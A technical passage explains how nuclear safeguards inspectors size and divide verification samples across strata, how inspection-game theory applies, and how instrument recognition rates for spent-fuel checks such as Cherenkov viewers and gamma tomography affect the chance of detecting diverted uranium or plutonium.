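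The IAEA's 2022 glossary describes a similar arrangement, called a nested sampling plan. Planners calculate one total sample and divide it among two or three methods, keeping the number of the most precise measurements as low as possible. The uranium feed can serve as an illustration. Suppose the crude test has a γ of 0.2, and non-destructive assay has a standard deviation of 1%, so that it reliably exposes losses of 4%. For smaller losses, inspectors need laboratory analysis. The same formula then gives three sample sizes:

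| Missing from each falsified container | Fewest containers to falsify | Least accurate method that works | Containers to measure at least this well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% or more | 75 | Crude test | 470 |
| 4% to 20% | 375 | Non-destructive assay | 96 |
| Less than 4% | 1,875 | Laboratory analysis | 20 |

A more accurate method also detects the larger defects, so inspectors can visit 470 containers instead of 586. They pick the containers at random, send material from 20 to the laboratory, assay another 76 and give the remaining 374 the crude test. They then have a 95% chance of catching each type of falsification, as long as the loss from each container is large enough for the laboratory to detect.

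Inspectors still need the D statistic to detect smaller losses. Krieger, Bevill and colleagues write in *The effectiveness of sampling plans* that the IAEA's plans assume item-by-item tests, although the D statistic for a stratum is better at detecting bias defects. They analyze plans that use both tests to see whether inspectors could reach the required detection probability with smaller samples. In simulations by Burr and colleagues, D did better when the falsifications were spread over many items, but item-by-item tests did better when the operator had falsified ten of 200 items by a large amount.

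## Game theory: dividing the sample among different groups of items

In the IAEA's example of a uranium fuel plant, a diverter can take material from any of the seven strata. Together the strata hold 67,730 items, ranging from 20 kg containers of feed to items with less than half a kilogram of uranium each. Planners have to decide how many items to check in each stratum.

### Why planners sort the items first

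Planners group items into strata by content and by how inspectors can measure them. Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021) explain in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* that large and small items ideally go in different strata, as do uniform and uneven material. Planners can then use one average content and one set of measurement errors for all the items in a stratum.

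Sorting also lets inspectors concentrate on the items that would give a diverter the most material. If inspectors picked the 994 items for the manual's crude checks at random from the whole plant, they would check about 1.5% of each kind. A diverter would then empty 75 feed containers, and the sample would miss them all 33% of the time. Inspectors would need about 2,650 checks to reduce that chance to 5% without sorting. The stratified plan achieves 5% with 994 checks because it covers 3.9% of the feed containers, 1% of the 5 kg containers in the second stratum and only 0.1% of the smallest items.

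### A theft split among the strata

Each stratum's sample is large enough to detect the loss of 1,500 kg from that stratum. But a diverter could take about 214 kg from each of the seven strata, and each sample would then have a 65% chance of finding nothing. To have a 95% chance of detecting a 214 kg loss in every stratum, inspectors would have to check 2,927 feed containers instead of 470.

They don't need to, because the diverter has to escape detection in all seven strata, and 0.65 to the seventh power is about 0.05. The same holds for any other split. Let M_k be the amount taken from stratum k. The stratum has N_k items with an average content of x_k, and inspectors check n_k of them.

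- The diverter empties M_k/x_k items in stratum k, so the sample there misses them all with probability β_k = (1 − n_k/N_k)^(M_k/x_k).
- Planners size each sample to the whole goal amount, so n_k = N_k(1 − β^(x_k/M)). This makes 1 − n_k/N_k equal to β^(x_k/M).
- Substituting this into the first expression cancels x_k and leaves β_k = β^(M_k/M).
- If the samples are independent, the probability that they all miss is the product of the β_k, which is β^(ΣM_k/M). The amounts M_k add up to M, so the exponent is 1 and the product is β.

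Each kilogram taken multiplies the diverter's chance of escaping detection by the same factor, about 0.998 in this plant, whichever stratum it comes from.

The manual tests this result on three ways of taking 1,500 kg:

| Stratum | Items | Uranium per item (kg) | Items checked | Strategy 1 (kg taken) | Strategy 2 (kg taken) | Strategy 3 (kg taken) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (feed) | 12,000 | 20 | 470 | 600 | 400 | 760 |
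| 2 | 47,760 | 5 | 475 | 600 | 1,000 | 220 |
| 3 | 2,770 | 0.4332 | 3 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1,800 | 4 | 15 | 80 | 0 | 280 |
| 5 | 800 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 6 | 1,800 | 4 | 15 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 7 | 800 | 5 | 8 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| **Chance that every sample misses** | | | | **0.0443** | **0.0494** | **0.0430** |

All three results are slightly below the design value of 0.05 because planners round each sample up. Rounding matters most in small samples. For stratum 3, the formula gives 2.4 checks and inspectors make 3, so a diverter who takes 120 kg there has a 74% chance of escaping detection in that sample, instead of 79%.

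The proof also works for medium falsifications, with γx_k in place of x_k. *Some Sample-Size Considerations in Material Accountancy Verification* (Sanborn, 1981) derives smaller samples for these falsifications, with a detection probability that still depends on the total amount falsified and not on how the diverter distributes it.

### The minimax solution

The product rule shows that the plan works against any split, but not that it is the best use of the inspectors' time. Rudolf Avenhaus, who helped write the manual, and other researchers treated the problem as a game. The diverter chooses the split with the best chance of escaping detection, and the inspector chooses the sample sizes that make this chance as small as possible, which game theorists call a minimax solution.

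If checks cost the same in every stratum, the minimax solution given by the IAEA divides them in proportion to the material each stratum holds. The total number of checks, n, comes from

β = (1 − M/ΣN_k x_k)^n

The goal amount of 1,500 kg is about 0.3% of the plant's 502,400 kg. If a diverter takes 0.3% of every stratum by emptying items, a check in any stratum has a 0.3% chance of finding an empty one. The inspector needs about 1,002 checks for a 95% chance of detection. The feed stratum holds 48% of the uranium, so it gets 479 checks, compared with 470 under the standard formula. The second stratum gets 477 instead of 475, and the other five get the same number under both methods.

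The results are so close because both formulas reduce to nearly the same approximation, n_k ≈ (N_k x_k/M) × ln(1/β). They differ slightly because the minimax formula assumes that inspectors could pick the same container twice.

The two formulas give similar results only when each item holds a small part of the goal amount, although the manual calls them equivalent "for all practical purposes". For a store of 100 containers that each hold half the goal amount, the standard formula gives 78 checks for a 95% detection probability, while the minimax formula gives 149, which is more than the number of containers.

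Once planners have fixed M and β, inspection costs do not affect the sample sizes, since the approximation above contains no cost term. They determine how much the whole plan costs or, if the budget is fixed, how low β can be. Suppose a feed check takes twice as long as any other, so that the 95% plan takes as long as 1,464 ordinary checks. If inspectors have time for only 994 ordinary checks, their best choice is to cut every sample by about a third, which raises the diverter's chance of escape to about 13%. Cutting only the feed checks, from 470 to 235, would save the same amount of time, but the diverter could then take everything from the feed and escape 23% of the time.

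### Later work on inspection games

Avenhaus, Bernhard von Stengel and Zamir extended this reasoning to inspection in general in *Inspection Games* (1995), treating inspection as a statistical test against an opponent. According to *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), they split the problem into two games. In the first, the false alarm probability is fixed, the violator chooses the method of violation with the best chance of escaping detection, and the inspector chooses the test that minimizes that chance. In the second, the violator decides whether to violate at all, and the solution gives the best false alarm probability and how often the violator acts illegally.

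Planners who calculate sample sizes need only the game about concealment, so they don't have to put a value on a bomb or a false accusation. The same division applies in *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020), which is mainly about when inspectors should visit. Akira Okada notes in the foreword that the best strategies against an operator who is already cheating depend only on technical quantities such as detection probabilities. Models of deterrence also have to include political quantities, namely how much each side values the possible outcomes.

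The inspector can also gain by announcing a strategy and committing to it, which Avenhaus and Zamir call leadership. In the uranium plant, a diverter who knows all seven sample sizes still has only a 5% chance of escaping detection. Inspectors only need to keep secret which containers they will pick.

McCann and Dahan (2025), in *Inspection Games with Incomplete Information and Heterogeneous Resources*, reach a similar conclusion for smuggling. Their inspector assigns scanners, dogs and other resources with different detection rates to places that can each hold a limited number of illegal items. Neither side knows exactly what resources the other has. The inspector's best strategy equalizes the detection probability within groups of locations, and the inspector gains nothing by hiding the detection rates from the smuggler. Knowing more about the smuggler does help, and in a case study of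 Californian ports, better information about drug shipments raised the value of the drugs found by up to $20.04 million a year.

McCann and Dahan's solution also leaves some locations uninspected, which would be a mistake in the uranium plant. Stratum 3 gets only three checks, but if inspectors skipped them, a diverter could take all 1,200 kg there without risk. The other 300 kg would have to come from the remaining strata, and the diverter would escape 55% of the time. Inspectors in the smuggling model try to maximize the expected value of what they find, while IAEA inspectors try to find at least one falsified item.

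### Checking some items more often than others

The stratified plan already gives items unequal chances of selection. Inspectors are about four times as likely to pick a 20 kg feed container as a 5 kg container, in proportion to the uranium a diverter would get from each. They might want to favor the feed even more if they thought it was an especially attractive target.

Suppose the inspectors move 100 checks from the second stratum to the feed. A diverter who takes everything from the feed now escapes detection 2.6% of the time instead of 5%, but one who takes everything from the second stratum escapes 9.4% of the time. A diverter who knows about the change will choose the second stratum. The inspectors gain only if there is at least a 65% chance that the diverter will choose the feed anyway.

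*Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations* (Hoogstrate and Klaassen, 2013) works out how much inspectors can gain when the adversary doesn't react. It assumes exactly one item is bad and the inspector knows each item's probability of being the bad one. An inspector who can choose the order should check items from most to least suspicious. Suppose ten of 100 containers have a 5% chance each and the other 90 share the remaining 50% equally. Checking the ten first finds the bad container after 30.5 checks on average, compared with 50.5 in random order.

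Sometimes the inspector can only set the chance of picking each item and may pick the same one repeatedly, as with travelers passing a checkpoint. The best weights are then proportional to the square roots of the probabilities. In the example, each of the ten containers is nine times as suspicious as any of the others, so the inspector should pick it three times as often. The average search then takes 80 checks, compared with 100 under equal weights. Weights proportional to suspicion itself would also take 100 checks, because the inspector would keep returning to the same few containers.

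But an adversary who knows the square-root weights can put the bad item among the 90 less suspicious containers, where finding it takes 120 checks on average. If inspectors can make only ten checks and always start with the ten suspicious containers, they will never find it. Weighting by suspicion is safer when the target can't react to the sampling plan, as with contamination in a room. *Design Stratified Compliance*, a sampling design from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, groups locations, such as the rooms of a building, by their risk of being unacceptable.

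### What the product rule assumes

The multiplication is valid only if inspectors draw each stratum's sample independently. Strata 4 and 6 of the uranium plant both have 1,800 items of 4 kg, so an inspector might use the same list of random numbers for both. A diverter who knew this could take 750 kg from each stratum by emptying 188 items at the same positions on the two lists. Either both samples would include an empty item or neither would, so the chance of escape would be about 19%, compared with about 4% for independent samples.

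The rule also assumes that the diverter needs one goal amount in total. When the strata hold different materials, planners must add up fractions of a significant quantity instead of kilograms. The strata can be in different facilities, as long as one diverter could combine the material. Two states acting separately would each need a full goal amount, and each would have to escape only its own inspections. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* (Avenhaus and Kilgour, 2003) studies how an inspector should divide a fixed budget among such independent parties.

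The formula also allows fractions of an item to be falsified, although a real diverter has to falsify whole items. Bevill and colleagues illustrate the effect with an invented but realistic enrichment plant that has 500 cylinders of enriched uranium, each holding 60 kg of uranium-235. The goal amount is 75 kg, so a diverter who uses only this stratum has to falsify at least two cylinders. Emptying just one provides 80% of the goal amount with an 8.8% chance of detection, because inspectors measure 44 of the 500 cylinders. The diverter can take the rest as 4,040 kg of depleted uranium, with a 2.6% chance of detection. The overall chance of detection for this split is 11.2%, compared with at least 15.5% if the diverter uses only one of these two strata. The plant's natural uranium has the lowest detection probability of any single stratum, 13.2%, but the diverter's best split doesn't use it.

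Planners can guard against this by using the fractional number of defects, 75/60 = 1.25, in the standard formula. For a 90% detection target, that gives 421 cylinders to check, compared with only 342 if they first round up to two defects. With the smaller sample, a diverter could empty one cylinder, take the rest from another stratum and escape detection 20% of the time, twice the intended 10%.

Imperfect measurements complicate the calculation further, because the chance of recognizing a defect depends on how much the diverter takes from each item. In Bevill and colleagues' plutonium example, the detection probability is at least 90.8% for a theft from any one of four strata, but splitting the theft among strata lowers it to 84.6%. The true minimum may be lower still, since their method tries only a limited set of amounts for each stratum. For the enrichment plant, trying 810,000 combinations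 took 15 seconds on top of the preparatory calculations. Combining the strata two at a time and discarding the diverter's inferior options gave the same answer in under 0.3 seconds. With a fast enough method, planners could distribute a fixed number of checks among the strata to minimize the chance that the diverter's best split succeeds.

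## Numerical tests of the formulas' assumptions

Planners who use the standard formulas approximate the exact detection probability, treat all items in a stratum as containing the same amount of nuclear material, and assume that a diverter takes the same amount from each falsified item. Statisticians, many of them at the IAEA or Forschungszentrum Jülich, a German research center, have calculated what happens when these simplifications fail.

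### The standard formula against an exact calculation

*Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, by Thomas Krieger and Tom Burr of the IAEA, shows that the standard formula adds at most three unnecessary items to a sample in all cases relevant to safeguards. The result comes from a review of the agency's statistical methods. Krieger and Burr recommend the exact calculation where samples are expensive.

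How much three extra items matter depends on the time and effort needed to check each one. In *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds*, Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues (2019) plan the inspection of 2,500 spent fuel assemblies, each a bundle of 96 fuel pins containing about 2 kg of plutonium in total. The slowest instrument, a gamma tomograph, images the cross-section of an assembly and takes seven minutes per assembly. For a 90% detection probability, the formula gives 380 tomograph measurements and the exact calculation gives 379. The whole plan takes about 53 hours, so saving one measurement is trivial. Three unnecessary laboratory analyses would matter more, because each requires taking material from a container and shipping it.

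Lee (2026) ran an exact method and the IAEA's approximate one on the 2025 inventory of a working uranium fuel plant with 19 strata. Both methods gave the same number of items to inspect in every stratum, 137 in total. The paper, *Feasibility Demonstration of SAMEVAL and MUFEVAL for National Safeguards Inspections*, describes software from the Korea Institute of Nuclear Nonproliferation and Control (KINAC), which carries out South Korea's own inspections.

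The two methods differed only in how they divided the items among instruments in three strata. Across two of these strata, the exact method replaced a total of three intermediate measurements with crude ones, which Lee counts as a lighter burden. In the third, it replaced three crude measurements with intermediate ones. Both plans therefore had 83 crude measurements, 50 intermediate ones and four of the most precise kind over the whole plant.

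KINAC's exact method also allows for measurements that fail to expose a defect. Suppose an instrument has a standard deviation of 5%, and inspectors count an item as defective if its measured value differs from its declared value by more than three standard deviations. By KINAC's formula, they would then have an 89% chance of identifying a container missing 20% of its content when they measured it. If 375 of the 12,000 uranium feed containers were each 20% short and inspectors measured 96 with this instrument, the chance of missing all the defects would be 6.5%, compared with just under 5% if the instrument exposed every defect it measured.

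Imperfect recognition also makes it harder to choose an approximation. *comparison sample size calculation algorithms* (1997) points out that two binomial formulas can approximate the exact one, and that planners don't always know which is suitable until they have calculated the sample size. The IAEA method in Lee's comparison switches between two such formulas.

Even an exact formula can give too small a sample if a planner enters a fractional number of defects. In Wendelberger's case of 78 items and 2.34 defects, mathematical software accepts the fraction and returns a sample size of 56 instead of 58.

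The IAEA is developing newer algorithms in a prototype called SAMPLAN. Bevill, Binner and Norman write in *SAMPLAN* that the aim is to reach the required detection probability with as little inspection time, shipping, laboratory work and disruption to the plant as possible.

### Containers with unequal contents

A diverter who starts with the fullest containers needs fewer of them than planners calculate from the average content. The table shows how much this can matter for the stratum of 360 containers of plutonium powder, where inspectors sample 48 to have a 95% probability of detecting an 8 kg loss. It changes only how the contents vary, keeping the average content and the sample fixed.

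| Contents of the 360 containers | Containers to empty | Chance that 48 checks miss them all |
|---|---|---|
| All 0.375 kg | 22 | 3.9% |
| Normally distributed, standard deviation 10% | About 18 | About 7% |
| Half hold 0.25 kg, half hold 0.5 kg | 16 | 9.6% |

The effect can be greater in a larger stock, because its fullest containers are likely to be further above the average. If the 12,000 feed containers also varied by 10%, a diverter could get 1,500 kg of uranium from about 59 of them instead of 75. The planned sample of 470 would then miss all of them about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

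Jaech and Donoho studied the same problem in 1989. They began with contents that cluster around a few values, as in the last row of the table, then considered more general variation. They correct the sample size using the average content and its spread, assuming a particular diversion strategy. For the last row, planners who assume the diverter empties 16 containers would need 61 checks.

Sorting the containers by how full they are avoids the extra work. If planners put the 180 fuller containers in one stratum and the other 180 in a second, the standard formula gives 31 checks for the first and 17 for the second, still 48 in total. The detection probability is then back above 95% for a theft from either stratum.

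When item contents vary continuously, some variation remains within each stratum. Norman, Krieger and Burr (2017), in *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans*, treat each item's content as a random quantity and assume that the diverter empties as few items as possible. The number of emptied items and the required sample size then vary from one stock to another. They therefore calculate the expected sample size as a measure of cost and the expected chance of picking a falsified item as a measure of effectiveness.

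Sorting items into groups can also leave the detection probability slightly below the target when each item holds a large part of the goal amount. Krieger and colleagues give the example of a pond with 217 assemblies of 1.5 kg of plutonium and 297 of 3 kg. They calculate a separate sample for each group, large enough to detect the loss of 8 kg from that group with 90% probability. A diverter would need three assemblies from the second group to get 8 kg, so they size its sample to detect the loss of three. But the diverter can take two assemblies from that group, which yield 6 kg, and the other 2 kg in small amounts from the first group. The detection probability for this split is 88.1%.

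Adding seven checks in each group to the original total of 228 restored the 90% detection probability for every split of the theft in whole kilograms. When half-kilograms were included, a theft of 4.5 kg from one group and 3.5 kg from the other lowered the probability to 89.8%.

### Unequal removals

The IAEA's planners usually assume that a diverter takes the same amount from every falsified item. The same pond study tests this on 2,000 assemblies with 96 pins and 2 kg of plutonium each, so that 8 kg corresponds to 384 pins. The inspectors have three instruments:

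- A Cherenkov viewer detects a falsified assembly only if all its pins are missing.
- A digital Cherenkov camera detects it if at least 30% of the pins are missing.
- The tomograph detects even one missing pin.

For a 50% detection target, the best plan against equal removals assigns 59 assemblies to the viewer, 162 to the camera and 97 to the tomograph.

Krieger and colleagues then suppose that the diverter takes 30 pins from each of ten assemblies and four pins from each of 21 others. The detection probability is 91%, far above the target, because the diverter has falsified 31 assemblies and the tomograph can expose any of them. They report only 85% if inspectors draw the camera's sample before the tomograph's. But that calculation leaves out the chance that the tomograph exposes one of the ten assemblies with 30 missing pins. Including that chance gives 91% in either order.

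They leave open whether equal removals are always the worst case for the inspectors. In this pond, unequal removals can be worse. A diverter can take 95 pins from each of four assemblies, leaving one pin in each to defeat the viewer. That yields 380 pins, and the last four can come from a fifth assembly, where only the tomograph would detect the loss. The detection probability is then 45%, below the 50% target.

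As with the enrichment plant's cylinders, the gap comes from rounding up, here from 4.04 assemblies to 5. If planners use 4.04 in the standard formula instead, the combined sample for the camera and tomograph rises from 259 to 316, and the detection probability for this theft rises to 52%.

### Adding the D statistic to the item tests

*Optimal Tests for Verification Sampling Plans* (Krieger and Avenhaus, 2019) uses analysis and simulation to compare the IAEA's usual item-by-item tests alone, the D statistic alone, and both together. *The effectiveness of sampling plans* (Krieger and colleagues, 2023) examines the combination for a single stratum.

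The earlier example for sizing a D sample, a stock of 200 containers with 1 kg of plutonium each, also shows which losses each test detects better. Here 8 kg is missing, and inspectors measure 22 containers with errors of about 5% per measurement. An item counts as defective if its discrepancy exceeds three standard deviations, and D has a 5% false alarm probability.

| How the diverter takes 8 kg | Detection by item tests | Detection by D |
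|---|---|---|
| 40 g from each of 200 containers | 25% | 95% |
| 160 g from each of 50 containers | 96% | 86% |
| 1 kg from each of 8 containers | 62% | 63% |

A loss of 40 g is less than one standard deviation, so only D detects it reliably. A loss of 160 g is just over three standard deviations, so a single falsified container in the sample is often enough for an alarm. D is less reliable here because it depends on how many of the 50 falsified containers happen to be in the sample.

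In the last row, both tests depend on whether the sample includes an emptied container. Inspectors therefore still have to visit 63 containers to detect large losses with 95% probability, even if they add D. But adding D can reduce the number of precise measurements. With item tests alone, measuring all 200 containers would detect the 40 g losses only about 93% of the time, while 22 measurements are enough with D. Using both tests raises the false alarm probability to nearly 8%, unless inspectors raise the thresholds and accept a lower chance of detection.

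The advantage of D disappears when measurement errors are large. Burr, Krieger and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards*, also simulated 200 items of 15 kg each, with random errors of 10% and systematic errors of 5% for both the operator and the inspector. When ten items were falsified by 8 kg each and 30 items were measured, the item tests detected the loss 65% of the time and D detected it 27% of the time. The article reverses these two figures, but its own comment on them and a recalculation from the stated errors both support the order given here.

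With 30 falsified items, the item tests detected the loss 8% of the time and D detected it 15% of the time. But Burr and colleagues set D's threshold at one standard deviation, which D exceeds about 16% of the time when nothing is missing, so an alarm from D was no evidence of diversion in this case.

### Measurement errors in real plants

Calculation can determine how far an approximation departs from an exact formula, because both start from the same assumptions about the items and instruments, but it can't establish whether those assumptions hold in a plant. *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards* (Bonner, Burr and colleagues, 2017) describes why they may not. Inspectors often bring a detector to a site where conditions change over time, and the items may be uneven inside or unlike those used for calibration. Errors in the field can then be larger than those calculated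 from the physics of the instrument, a gap known as "dark uncertainty".

They give the example of a gamma-ray method for measuring uranium enrichment. Its random error can be below 0.5% under good conditions, but results from drums of uranium oxide suggest a larger error than expected. Underestimating the error can affect the sample size far more than the choice of formula. If the random error in the plutonium stock above were twice what planners assumed, D would need 86 measurements instead of 22.

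The South Korean plant has a similar problem. Lee lists seven items from 2023 to 2025 for which KINAC's enrichment measurements differed from the operator's by more than three standard deviations, some higher and some lower. The plant's unaccounted-for material also totaled about two significant quantities of uranium-235 over five accounting periods. This total was not statistically significant in any of the tests, and Lee suggests that biases in the measurements or the accounting process may explain it.

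## Instrument trials: how often a checked item is judged correctly

Planners who use the standard formula assume that inspectors recognize every falsified item they check. Instruments miss some, so planners need to know how often this happens and how many extra checks make up for it.

### Correcting the sample size

Let p be the probability that inspectors recognize a falsified item when they check it. A falsified item can escape in two ways. Either it is outside the sample, with probability 1 − n/N, or it is in the sample and the instrument misses it, with probability (n/N)(1 − p). These add up to 1 − pn/N. If there are d falsified items and each escapes independently, the chance that inspectors recognize none of them is about

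(1 − pn/N)^d

This is an approximation because inspectors never check the same item twice, but the error is usually small. If an inspector opens three of ten drums, two of the ten are empty and p is 0.5, the expression gives 72.3% and an exact calculation gives 71.7%. Setting the expression equal to β and solving for n gives

n = (N/p)(1 − β^(1/d))

The sample size is therefore inversely proportional to p. If 75 of the 12,000 containers of uranium feed are falsified, a 95% detection target requires 470 checks when p is 1 and 940 when p is 0.5. Inspectors who made only 470 checks when p was 0.5 would miss the diversion 23% of the time.

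Extra checks can't always make up for a weak instrument, because inspectors run out of items to check. Checking the whole stock still leaves a miss probability of (1 − p)^d. In the pond of 2,500 spent fuel assemblies, a diverter needs only four to get 8 kg of plutonium. If p is 0.5, inspectors who check all 2,500 miss all four with probability 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, so they can't reach a 95% target. The formula gives a sample of 2,636, more than the pond contains. The inspectors need a better instrument, or a second measurement that can detect a diversion the first missed.

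For some falsifications, p is zero. Krieger and colleagues consider a case where inspectors check all 2,000 assemblies, each containing 4 kg of plutonium. The inspectors look at 1,980 with a Cherenkov viewer (the ICVD) and measure the other 20 with a gamma tomograph. The viewer exposes only assemblies with no fuel pins left, so if a diverter leaves one pin in each falsified assembly, only the 20 tomograph measurements can detect the diversion. The detection probability is about 3%.

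### Warheads among satellites

A proposal for verifying compliance with the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit but does not provide for verification, uses the same arithmetic. Huber (2026), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, simulates inspector satellites that aim a beam of high-energy photons at a target and count the neutrons that come back. The targets are 7,852 Starlink communications satellites. Huber designs each inspection to recognize a warhead with 90% probability.

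Suppose inspectors check a random tenth of the satellites and have a 90% chance of recognizing a warhead on any satellite they check. If five satellites carry warheads, the chance of finding none is (1 − 0.9 × 0.1)^5, or 62.4%, so the violator has a 37.6% chance of being caught. That chance is 9% with one warhead and about 85% with 20. Huber suggests that 37% may be enough to deter a violator, although a clean result would be weak evidence that there are few warheads. If every number of warheads is equally likely beforehand, a clean result leaves only a 43% probability that there are five or fewer.

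Only the product of p and the sampled fraction matters here, so doubling either has the same effect. In Huber's simulations, checking a tenth of the satellites takes 16–21 inspector satellites, and checking a fifth takes 24–28. Checking every satellite takes 69, and the chance of finding a single warhead is still only 90%.

Huber also sets a false alarm probability of one in 1,000 per inspection. Checking every satellite would then produce about eight false alarms, and the 10% sample would have a 54% chance of at least one. After an alarm, an inspector satellite would take a second, closer measurement and look for gamma rays from continuing fission, so Huber treats the final false alarm rate as zero. But the second measurement could miss a real warhead. If it confirmed only 90% of them, the overall p would fall to 81% and the risk of discovery with five warheads to about 34%. These values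 of p all come from simulation, and engineers still have to develop a suitable laser for use in space.

### Calculating recognition from measurement errors

For items that inspectors weigh or assay, planners can calculate p from the measurement errors. The IAEA's *International Target Values* lists, as standard deviations, the random and systematic errors that measurers should be able to achieve in routine work with each method and material. These errors determine R and S in the formula for the D statistic. For tests on single items, planners combine the operator's and inspector's errors by adding their squares and taking the square root. Errors of 3% and 4% give a standard deviation of 5% for the difference between the two values.

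If the alarm threshold is three standard deviations, or 15%, a container that is 15% short triggers an alarm half the time, and one that is 10% short does so 16% of the time. For a 20% loss, the chance of an alarm, p, is 84%, or 89% if the error shrinks with the remaining content, as in KINAC's calculation. Planners can allow for missed losses by dividing the sample size by p. When p is 89%, the 96 measurements for the uranium feed increase to about 107.

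Inspectors in a particular plant may not achieve the target values. If the real standard deviation were 10% and the threshold stayed at 15%, the chance of recognizing a 20% loss would fall from 84% to 69%. About 7% of sound containers, or six in a sample of 96, would also trigger an alarm.

### Cherenkov viewers

Spent fuel is harder to describe with a single error, because the instruments don't measure its plutonium directly. Krieger and colleagues instead set p to either 0 or 1 for each share of missing pins, using thresholds from field trials with several fuel types.

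With the ICVD, the inspector only has to distinguish fuel from a dummy, but even this can be difficult because radiation from neighboring fuel can produce light around a dummy. Young, Nilsson and colleagues tested this effect at two Swedish reactors in *Cerenkov Light Images of LWR Non-Fuel Assemblies* (1989), using two kinds of dummy, one with helium-filled pins and one without pins. In a companion study, *Cerenkov Light Images of Irradiated LWR Fuel Assemblies* (1989), they compared three types of viewer on real fuel that had cooled for six months to seven years.

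Canadian and Swedish researchers tested a prototype of the DCVD digital camera on fuel from boiling-water reactors, including several assemblies with missing pins. According to their report for SKI, then Sweden's nuclear inspectorate, the missing pins were easy to detect unless the assembly's lifting handle hid them. Viewing the assembly at an angle showed promise for detecting the hidden ones too.

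The camera's great advantage is speed. Each measurement takes a few seconds and nobody has to move the fuel, so the IAEA has used it on entire ponds with thousands of assemblies, as Orton, Parise and colleagues (2017) report in *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Experience Verifying Spent Fuel*. It also reduces the number of slower measurements needed. For 2,000 assemblies with 4 kg of plutonium each and a 90% target, Krieger and colleagues' plan requires 1,072 tomograph measurements if inspectors have only the ICVD as a second instrument, but 560 if they have the DCVD. At their estimate of seven minutes per tomograph measurement and one per camera measurement, the DCVD saves about 46 hours.

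This saving depends on the camera's threshold, which Krieger and colleagues set at 30% of the pins. Branger (2018) writes in *Improved Cherenkov Light Prediction Model for Enhanced DCVD Performance* that removing 50% of the pins should reduce the light by at least 30%. If inspectors set the alarm at a 30% drop in light, removing 30% of the pins may not trigger it.

Krieger and colleagues' plan for a pond of 2,500 assemblies has 172 ICVD, 543 DCVD and 379 tomograph measurements. If the DCVD camera's true threshold is 50%, a diverter can take 47 of the 96 pins from each of nine assemblies, and only the tomograph can detect the loss. The detection probability then falls from 90% to 77%, and restoring it would take about 564 tomograph measurements instead of 379.

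A sharp threshold is a simplification. Inspectors compare the measured light with a prediction based on the fuel's history, and the older prediction model that Branger describes assumed a standard history and ignored light caused by neighboring assemblies. If measured and predicted values for intact assemblies differed with a standard deviation of 15%, a 30% limit would produce false alarms for 2.3% of them, or 57 in a pond of 2,500. With a standard deviation of 8%, there would probably be none. In both cases, an assembly that had lost exactly 30% of its light would trigger an alarm only half the time.

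Measuring these rates directly would require many assemblies with known defects, and few exist. Chen, Grape and colleagues therefore used simulations to supplement measurements at Sweden's central store for spent fuel (*Partial Defect Verification Using the DCVD*, 2011). Branger, Elter and colleagues simulated assemblies with 30% of the pins removed or replaced by pins of low, medium or high density (*Combining DCVD Measurements At Different Alignments*, 2021). Because the DCVD camera is less sensitive near the edges of an assembly, they tested whether combining views from several positions would help.

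### Gamma tomography

Inspectors can use passive gamma emission tomography (PGET), which the IAEA approved at the end of 2017, to find single missing pins. The operator places an assembly inside an underwater ring, where 174 detectors rotate around it and record its gamma rays from 360 angles in about five minutes. Software then reconstructs two images, one of where the gamma rays come from and one of how strongly the material absorbs them. In many other kinds of emission tomography, the absorption is roughly known beforehand, but *Singular Stability Estimates for Passive Gamma Emission Tomography of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2026) treats both emission and absorption as unknown. A missing pin shows up as a spot with little emission and little absorption.

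*Fuel rod classification from Passive Gamma Emission Tomography (PGET)* (Virta, Backholm and colleagues, 2020) reports measurements of 78 fuel assemblies and seven non-fuel items at Finland's two nuclear power plants. Eight of the assemblies were missing one to three pins, and the software classified all the missing pins correctly. It also correctly classified water channels, where an assembly has no fuel by design, although the reconstruction started from the assumption that every position held a pin.

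Eight successes out of eight are consistent with a wide range of recognition rates. A true rate of only 69% would still give a 5% chance of eight successes in a row. To allow for a rate that low, planners would have to raise the number of tomograph measurements from 379 to about 550. The water channels provide further evidence that the method works, but a diverter chooses which pins to remove. In two of the eight assemblies, all the missing pins were at the corners. Missing pins are easier to see there than in the middle, because gamma rays from inner pins have to pass through the outer ones.

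False alarms were rare, and Virta and colleagues trace some to corner pins that are smaller and closer to the center than the software assumes. The software also classified two pins as missing because they had spent only half the usual time in the reactor and emitted less radiation. Even a low error rate per pin matters because each assembly has 96 pins. If the software wrongly classified one pin in 1,000 as missing, about 9% of intact assemblies would have at least one false alarm, or roughly 35 in a sample of 379.

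The results also depend on the reconstruction method. *Robust Model-Based Iteration for Passive Gamma Emission Tomography* (2026) compared several methods on real data from three types of assembly. All reconstructed a missing pin well, but the faster ones had trouble showing a central water channel clearly.

### An adversary who knows the instrument

When a pin is missing, water fills its place, and the tomograph can detect the difference. A diverter could instead put a substitute there. *Simultaneous Reconstruction of Emission and Attenuation in Passive Gamma Emission Tomography* (2019) suggests that this could be fresh nuclear fuel, which absorbs gamma rays strongly but emits almost none, or other material that has become radioactive in a reactor, which emits strongly but absorbs less. Krieger and colleagues leave substitutes out of their sampling plans.

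Eight of the assemblies in the Finnish trial contained pins with an additive that absorbs neutrons, and these pins can emit less radiation than their neighbors. The software correctly classified them as present. But Virta and colleagues conclude from these pins that a substitute similar to spent fuel would be very difficult to detect, and almost impossible if the fuel had spent little time in the reactor. They propose a third category, "abnormal", for pins that need further investigation. This could expose some substitutes, but inspectors would also have to investigate more pins that turn out to be harmless.

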